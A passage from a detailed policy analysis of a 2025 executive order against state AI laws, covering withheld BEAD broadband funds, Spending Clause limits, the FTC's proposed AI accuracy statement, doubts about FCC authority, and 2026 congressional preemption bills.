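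### Whether Commerce has published the list

Commerce did not publish its evaluation by the March 11 deadline. On April 24, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) included the evaluation among three items due on March 11 that agencies had not completed or announced. Andy Jung, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation on June 22, said that Commerce had "yet to publish" it. Some websites wrongly report that Commerce met the deadline. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* gives March 11 as the publication date and names laws that the evaluation supposedly criticized, including the Colorado AI Act and SB 53.

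No established outlet seems to have reported the list's publication since then, so Commerce had probably not released it by early December 2026. But Jung's article is the latest direct statement on this, and it was more than five months old by then.

### How $21 billion in broadband money came to be left over

BEAD began with the infrastructure law of 2021, which provided $42.45 billion to bring high-speed internet to places that lacked it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within Commerce, runs the program, and in June 2023 it divided the money among 56 states and territories. States planned to spend most of it on building networks, but they could also spend some on other ways to get people online, such as affordable devices and lessons in using them.

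Under Trump, NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) required states to favor the cheapest technology instead of giving preference to fiber-optic cable, which lowered the cost of their construction plans. NTIA also withdrew its approval for every non-deployment use, as Bullock explains. States therefore had a lot of money left over that they had no permission to spend. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) puts the remainder at roughly $21 billion, about half the program.

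Arielle Roth, who runs NTIA, attributes the remainder to the administration's focus on cheaper options. Democrats say the changes were meant to benefit Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service.

Section 5(a) would deny these leftover funds to states with listed AI laws. The order does not threaten the money states need for their approved networks. NTIA must also explain in its notice how differing state AI laws threaten broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks.

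California would very likely have a law on the list and could lose funding as a result. It has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

| California's BEAD money | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Allocation in 2023 | $1.86 billion |
| Construction funding accepted in November 2026 | $1.4 billion |
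| Remainder | $0.46 billion |

Under section 5(a), California could lose at most the $460 million remainder, and less if NTIA let it spend part of that sum on more construction. That remainder is about a quarter of the state's allocation but less than 0.2 percent of its annual budget, which exceeds $300 billion. About half the money is left over nationally, so many other states must have a larger share of their allocations at risk.

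### NTIA's missed deadlines

NTIA was supposed to issue its notice on AI laws in March 2026. That month it delayed its general guidance on non-deployment funds. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that Roth promised the general guidance "this summer" at a House hearing on June 30. When Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, asked about the AI notice, Roth spoke of a "symbiotic relationship" between broadband and AI but said there was "no final decision" and that whatever NTIA issued would comply with the law. Matsui replied that Congress had not made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI.

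On September 3, NTIA released part of the guidance. States will use some of the leftover money for a new round of construction aimed at places that still lack service but were not eligible for bidding the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). The notice left other uses to "subsequent guidance". Roll Call's article on the notice mentions no condition about AI laws. A day later, NTIA said that further guidance was not coming right away, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

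Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, led a letter from six senators asking Commerce to release the guidance. The other signers included Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican (Keith (2026), *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). Commerce had by then repeatedly missed its own deadlines, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026).

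The delay probably weakened the threat to withhold funding over AI laws. States with no significant AI laws were waiting for the same guidance, so a state that repealed its law could not expect to get its money sooner.

### California takes the money and disputes the terms

The conditions disputed so far concern telecommunications. On November 3, California announced that it was accepting its $1.4 billion. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that consumer advocates and telecom lawyers had objected because they feared the terms would effectively nullify the state's net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. California also wants to keep its carrier-of-last-resort rules, which require certain phone companies to serve anyone in their territory who asks.

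The California Public Utilities Commission accepted the grant terms but sent Commerce a letter saying that they were vague and did not override state law. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration gave the letter little weight. It is still unclear who is right, because a letter from one party does not change a grant agreement that both have accepted.

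As of early December 2026, no known BEAD condition concerns AI laws. If NTIA issues one, California may well respond in the same way. It would have a better argument this time, because AI laws lack the obvious connection to broadband that net neutrality has.

### Grants from other agencies

Section 5(b) covers much more money because it applies to every executive agency's discretionary grants, where the agency has some choice over who gets the money. A state without a conflicting AI law would have to refrain from enacting one, and a state with one would have to sign the binding promise not to enforce it. The section covers laws that the Task Force has challenged as well as laws on Commerce's list, so agencies don't need the list to act.

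Bullock estimates that federal grants to state and local governments total about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. He expects most of these grants to be safe, because Congress did not create them with AI laws in mind. But some statutes give agencies so much discretion that they can refuse a grant for almost any reason.

A promise not to enforce would also work badly for some laws. Illinois' biometric privacy act lets individuals sue companies directly, and an agreement between the state and a federal agency might not stop them. The legislature would have to change the act to end those lawsuits. Even where the state is the only enforcer, a governor who signed such an agreement might face a challenge in state court for suspending a law the legislature passed.

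There is no public sign that any agency has used section 5(b). *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in June 2026, said the White House had given no indication that it was withholding money from a state or suing over a state's AI law. The statement about lawsuits overlooks the Colorado case, so the report is not fully reliable. Agencies also publish grant terms in many separate documents, where a new condition could go unnoticed for some time.

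### Can the government attach these conditions?

A state can avoid a funding condition by refusing the money, so the anti-commandeering doctrine does not settle whether the condition is lawful. The limits on such conditions come from the Spending Clause, and the leading case is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told the Secretary of Transportation to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued and lost. The Supreme Court held that Congress may use money to get states to do things that it might not be able to order directly. But the condition must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending, and the pressure must not amount to compulsion.

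The Court found compulsion in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act expanded Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, and a state that refused to take part risked losing all its existing Medicaid money. That money made up over 10 percent of the average state's budget. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". In *Dole*, by contrast, South Dakota stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget.

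Bullock thinks the BEAD condition is arguably coercive. The argument looks weak on California's figures, since the state would lose a smaller share of its budget than South Dakota stood to lose, and would lose it only once. Coercion would become a serious issue if many agencies used section 5(b) together, because a state might then have to choose between its AI law and a substantial part of its federal funding.

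The states have a better argument about relatedness. In *Dole*, the drinking age was directly connected to road safety because teenagers were driving to states where they could drink. It is hard to see how requiring AI companies to publish safety plans would interfere with laying cable in a rural county. Bullock finds the order's attempt to link the two "hard to take seriously". The government's best reply, which a lenient judge might accept, is that people want fast internet partly to use AI, and that the Supreme Court has never struck down a condition for unrelatedness alone.

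The states' strongest argument is that Congress did not set this condition. The conditions in *Dole* and the Medicaid case were both in statutes, whereas this one would come from an agency following a presidential order. Congress gave NTIA a formula for dividing the money and said nothing about AI. In 2025, the Senate rejected a moratorium that would have tied some broadband money to AI laws. NTIA could respond that the BEAD statute lets it approve additional uses for the funds, but approving how a state spends a grant is different from restricting the state's laws.

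The timing also helps the states. They joined the program and had their construction plans approved under terms that did not mention AI, and the Supreme Court has said the government cannot surprise states with new conditions after they have accepted.

A recent case supports them. Trump's Department of Transportation tried to make every recipient of its grants help enforce federal immigration law. A group of states sued, and in November 2025 the federal district court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its powers under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily in violation of the Administrative Procedure Act, and violated the Spending Clause. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and Bullock cautioned in December 2025 that an appeals court or the Supreme Court might not uphold it. But it fits the pattern from Trump's first term, when most of the appeals courts that considered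 immigration conditions on police grants held that the Justice Department had no authority to add them, though the Second Circuit disagreed.

The BEAD statute makes a similar lawsuit much harder to win. One provision, 47 U.S.C. 1702(o), exempts NTIA's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which would probably rule out a claim that the agency acted arbitrarily. Another, 1702(n), requires courts to uphold NTIA's decisions, even those with serious legal errors, unless they result from something like corruption, fraud or misconduct.

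States could try to get around these provisions. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as blocking constitutional claims unless it clearly does so, which means states may still be able to make the Spending Clause argument. Bullock also notes that when a plaintiff claims an agency acted wholly outside its statute, courts sometimes treat the claim as not arising under that statute, so the statute's limits on review don't apply. This exception is narrow, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to "a Hail Mary pass".

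So the states would probably win a dispute over BEAD funding if a court fully considered their arguments, but a court might not reach them. Other grants do not generally come with these protections for the government, and the Rhode Island case is a closer guide to disputes over those grants.

A state that eventually won could still go years without its money. Bullock therefore considered section 5 the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. He expected Republican states to be more vulnerable, partly because their politicians have less incentive to fight the administration. He also quoted the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued during the moratorium debate that small rural states need broadband money while California and New York "can afford to take a pass".

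### What state legislatures did in 2026

States kept legislating despite the threat. They had enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to the tracking firm MultiState, cited by S&P Global. MultiState's count is broader than the Brennan Center's. By June 2026, states had introduced more AI bills than in 2025. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members include companies, told the Associated Press that Republicans were behind some of these bills.

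*CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar trend, with interest from both parties. CCIA is a technology trade association, and a growing patchwork of state laws helps the industry's case for federal preemption, but the other counts are consistent with its report.

Illinois is the clearest example of defiance. Its legislature passed a bill that borrowed from the California and New York laws on advanced models and also required developers to have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own safety policies. The vote was nearly unanimous, with Republican support. Asked about Trump's threat, the sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The bill was law by October, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a conservative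 think tank.

Colorado retreated, replacing its law with a much narrower one, though the lawsuit and the law's unpopularity in the state explain that better than the threat to its broadband money does. New York enacted its RAISE Act despite the order, but in its weakened form.

The Associated Press found that legislators had generally given up on sweeping AI bills in favor of narrower ones, such as limits on how chatbots interact with children. It traced the change to governors who had vetoed or derailed earlier bills because they seemed too hard on the industry. The funding threat may have added to legislators' caution, especially in the rural Republican states Bullock was worried about. However, counts of introduced bills don't measure how many legislators decided not to file one.

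## Federal rules that would override state law: the FTC, the FCC and Congress

A valid federal rule could displace every conflicting state law at once, while lawsuits and grant conditions put pressure on one state or one law at a time. Sections 6 to 8 of the order direct officials to seek such a rule from the FCC, the FTC and Congress. The FTC's policy statement is the weakest of the three, because it only announces how the agency reads a statute. An FCC regulation would have the force of law, but only if the FCC has authority over AI. Congress has the power to preempt most state AI laws, but it would have to agree on a bill to do so.

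### The FTC's theory of deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the test the FTC has used since 1983, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning it probably affects what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

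Section 7 of the order applies this test to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by predicted job performance. A state makes the company liable for unequal results, so the company adjusts the scores until men and women pass at similar rates. An employer who still thinks the scores reflect only predicted performance has arguably been misled. If state law requires the adjustment and federal law forbids it as deceptive, the company cannot obey both, and federal law prevails.

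This is a new use of the statute. Bullock found no case in which the FTC had used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Under President Biden, the agency had suggested that selling a racially biased algorithm could itself be unfair or deceptive, which is almost the reverse position, and it did not claim that this preempted any state law.

The FTC missed the order's March deadline and published a proposed statement on July 1, 2026. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) wrote that Colorado's AI law appears to "coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" to serve the state's ideological aims. It argued that federal law implicitly overrides a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Both sitting commissioners voted to seek comments.

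According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company that steers its system against consumers' reasonable expectations may break federal law even if it does so to comply with a state law. It may be able to avoid deception by telling the truth about what it designed the model to do. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the agency relies only on implied conflict, since Section 5 does not expressly preempt state law. The proposal leaves out hallucinations, the false answers that models give by mistake.

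The FTC's proposal uses Colorado's "recently revised" act as its main example. The revision removed most of what the executive order had criticized, as Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. It is hard to see how the remaining consumer notices would make an AI system's output less truthful.

### The case for the statement

The best argument for the FTC's proposal is about consumer protection and has little to do with preemption. People use AI systems to make decisions about their health, money and work, and they can't inspect a model to find out what its developer optimized it for. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, calls this "a genuine consumer protection concern" and says several parts of the proposal rest on well-established principles. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement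 Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, also treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue.

The job applicant example supports their argument. If a company advertises a tool as purely predicting performance but secretly adjusts it for something else, the FTC could bring a fairly ordinary deception case. It would have to decide only whether the buyer knew about the adjustment, not whether the adjustment was good or bad. The proposal is also narrower than a general federal duty to tell the truth because it excludes honest mistakes.

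But this argument supports making companies disclose how they steer their models. It does not show that a state cannot require the steering.

### Why the preemption claim is weak

In December 2025, before the FTC had written anything, Bullock raised two objections. One was that the original Colorado law could require an untruthful output only if some other valid law already required one, because it prohibited only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact. This argument has some merit, but it depends on how broad those other laws are, and companies afraid of liability often do more than a statute requires.

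Bullock's other objection, that disclosure can cure deception, is more damaging to the FTC's argument. Even if a state law pushed a company to alter its outputs, the company could tell its customers, who would then not be deceived. The FTC accepts in its own proposal that this may work. A company can therefore obey both laws by altering its outputs and disclosing the change, unless the state forbids the disclosure. Colorado's original law, by contrast, required extensive disclosure.

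The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group usually skeptical of regulation, similarly told the FTC that state AI laws generally do not make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* adds that courts often presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless it clearly said so. The Office of Legal Counsel rejects that presumption, but the FTC would have trouble even without it, because it would still have to find a real conflict.

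The FTC could reply that some disclosures do not work. Few people read the small print, and a user who asks a chatbot a question may never see a notice on the developer's website. If only a prominent, constant warning will work, complying with both laws becomes expensive, but expense alone doesn't create a conflict. The agency would have to rely on the looser argument that the state law obstructs the purposes of the federal one. But the purpose of Section 5 is to protect consumers from deception, and state laws have long done that too. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that supports preemption by Congress, pointed out in a March letter that Section 5 does not expressly preempt any state law.

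A formal regulation would give the FTC a better chance of overriding state law. *A view from DC*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes a 1980s FTC rule that banned certain aggressive debt collection tactics. Some states expressly allowed those tactics, and creditors sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the rule because the FTC had limited it to overriding state laws that directly conflicted with it. To do the same for AI, the FTC would have to identify specific deceptive practices and complete a slow rulemaking. The order asks the FTC only for a policy statement, which does not bind courts.

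### Free speech objections

In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that no "unaltered" model exists for the FTC to protect. After its initial training, a language model mostly predicts text and is not much use for practical tasks. Developers then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers, and each step involves a judgment about what a good answer is.

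The groups argue that the First Amendment protects these judgments. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that social media platforms engage in expression when they choose which posts to show and how to arrange them. The groups compare the proposal to a rule requiring any newspaper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer. (xAI relied on the same basic principle against Colorado, when it argued that building a model is expression.)

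The groups also accuse the FTC of taking sides. The proposal's examples of suppressed accuracy include a developer that tries to correct "historical injustices" and a company that pursues "so-called 'equity'". They warn that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety.

The newspaper comparison goes a little too far. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising, and the groups accept that the FTC can police what AI companies claim in their marketing. An AI company that promised a politically neutral model and secretly trained it to favor one party could not easily defend the promise as an editorial choice. But the FTC has difficulty finding such promises. Sayyed argues that marketing taglines are usually puffery, vague boasting that no reasonable customer relies on. The International Center for Law &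 Economics looked at what the major AI companies tell their users and concluded that the FTC may have no viable basis for a case. Without an explicit promise, the agency would have to rely on an implied promise of accuracy in every answer. It would then be judging the answers themselves, which is where the free speech objection is strongest.

Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) also complains that the FTC has not identified a single deceived consumer. The title refers to the agency's 1978 proposal to restrict television advertising of sugary foods to children. Congress then cut back the agency's powers.

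Comments on the proposal closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. A draft gives a company even less protection against a state lawsuit than a final statement would. But a developer that expects an FTC investigation may still drop an adjustment that a state wants, or start disclosing it, without any court deciding whether the FTC is right.

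### The FCC's missing proceeding

Section 6 directs the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. Bullock thinks the likely targets are transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The standard would replace their requirements with federal ones, which might be lighter.

The FCC's 90-day deadline depends on Commerce's list. In June, Andy Jung wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation that Commerce's delay had left the FCC "in limbo", and the FCC does not appear to have opened the proceeding since then. The order does not stop the FCC from starting early, so the missing list may be a convenient reason to put off a difficult legal question.

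It is unclear whether the FCC has any power over AI models. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the agency regulate telecommunications services, which carry information between people without changing it. An AI model produces information, and it can run on a computer that isn't connected to a network. The FCC does have some authority over AI in telephone calls. In 2024, it ruled that the restrictions on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. But that ruling was about the use of the telephone network and did not address how companies build or document their models.

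FCC Chairman Brendan Carr has been noncommittal. After the White House raised the idea of FCC preemption in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, he said the agency was "taking a look" at whether the Communications Act gives it that authority.

Even some people who want to override state AI laws doubt that the FCC can do it. Lawrence Spiwak, a telecommunications lawyer who strongly supports preemption, studied the precedents and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility", as Bullock reports. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, who usually favors a more active FCC, essentially agrees with him. TechFreedom (2025) told the White House that preemption of "intrusive and potentially destructive" state laws was necessary but "must come from Congress, not the FCC".

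The FCC would have had a better chance ten years ago, when courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine and accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in 2024, so judges now decide for themselves what the Communications Act means. In January 2025, a federal appeals court did so and rejected the FCC's claim that broadband internet access is a telecommunications service. The case for classifying a chatbot as one is far weaker, because a chatbot only uses broadband to deliver its answers.

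The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. It requires an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. The Communications Act of 1934, which was written for telephones and radio, is unlikely to give the FCC clear authority over AI models.

A 2019 ruling on net neutrality leaves the FCC little room to argue that it can preempt state rules without imposing many of its own. The FCC had given up its authority to regulate broadband providers' conduct and tried to stop states from regulating that conduct themselves. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the agency can't preempt state rules in an area it has no power to regulate. The Communications Act does let the FCC override state rules that prevent a company from offering telecommunications services, but a requirement that AI developers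 publish safety plans doesn't do that.

Another statute, the Defense Production Act, could support a reporting requirement. The Biden administration proposed one under that act for developers of the most advanced models. But the Commerce Department has historically used that power, and Bullock knows of no comparable authority for the FCC.

### What the White House asked Congress to do

Section 8 of the order calls for a legislative recommendation, which may not propose preempting lawful state AI laws on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or state governments' purchase and use of AI. These exemptions do not limit what Congress can pass.

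The White House published its recommendations on March 20, 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the main request is for Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could not regulate AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. They could still decide where companies build data centers and how their own police and schools use AI.

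The White House's recommendation may protect fewer child safety laws than the order required. The order's exemption covers child safety laws about AI. According to Biometric Update, the recommendation would let states enforce "laws of general applicability", including laws that protect children. A law against child abuse images would survive because it applies to everyone, but a law written specifically for AI companion chatbots, which many states considered in 2026, is not obviously a law of general applicability.

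### The 2026 bills

Members of Congress have proposed quite different kinds of preemption.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn draft, March | Laws that conflict with its provisions | No known expiry |
| Young–Cantwell bill | None expressly, though Jung expects implied preemption | No known expiry |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Three years |
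| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft, September | State AI laws, with the exact scope unpublished | Unpublished |

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, called her draft the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Jung says it would preempt state laws that conflict with it. A state law that adds to the federal duties without contradicting them might survive, depending on how judges interpret "conflict".

Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, have proposed giving a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The center would help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung argues that this would let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation and so displace state law by implication. That seems optimistic, because voluntary best practices are not binding.

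The most detailed compromise came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their Great American AI Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws about its use or deployment. The preemption would end after three years, which would give Congress a reason to revisit the subject and states the prospect of regaining their powers.

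A summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) gives two California laws as examples of what the draft would override. One requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, whereas the draft would concentrate transparency duties on the most advanced developers. The other requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would override part of that law and have a federal agency write voluntary standards.

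The fate of most other state laws would depend on whether they regulate the development of AI or its use. A rule about how employers use hiring software would survive. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools probably would too, since the draft preserves state laws on "offering" an AI product. Safety laws are harder to classify. SB 53, for example, covers both how a developer manages risks and what it reports when it releases a model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt three state laws on frontier developers.

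That possibility led people who liked much of the rest of the draft to withhold their support. LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for the most advanced systems but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. According to Jung, the AI company Anthropic wanted courts to resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states. A commission of House Democrats said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

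By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a much stronger federal role. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks among Majority Leader John Thune, fellow Republican Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under their draft, developers of the most capable models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, and they still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

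This is far from the "minimally burdensome" framework in Trump's order, but it addresses one of the best objections to the 2025 moratorium, which was that Congress would remove state rules and put nothing in their place.

### After the midterm elections

Congress did not pass a preemption law before the November elections. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs.

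The Democrats' victory in the midterms makes a bare ban on state regulation very unlikely. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a party more interested in new safeguards. But Democrats cannot easily pass their own version either. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who wants light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

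Trump cannot get preemption without Democratic votes, and Democrats cannot get binding safety rules without his signature or many Republican votes. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard.

The hardest part of any deal would be deciding whether that standard is a floor or a ceiling. A floor would require every developer to meet the federal requirements and let states add stricter ones. Many Democrats could accept that, but companies would still face different rules in different states, which is the problem preemption is supposed to solve. A ceiling would give companies one set of rules, but it would stop California or Illinois from going further if the federal rules proved too weak. An expiry date like the one in the Obernolte–Trahan draft is a possible compromise.

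The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.
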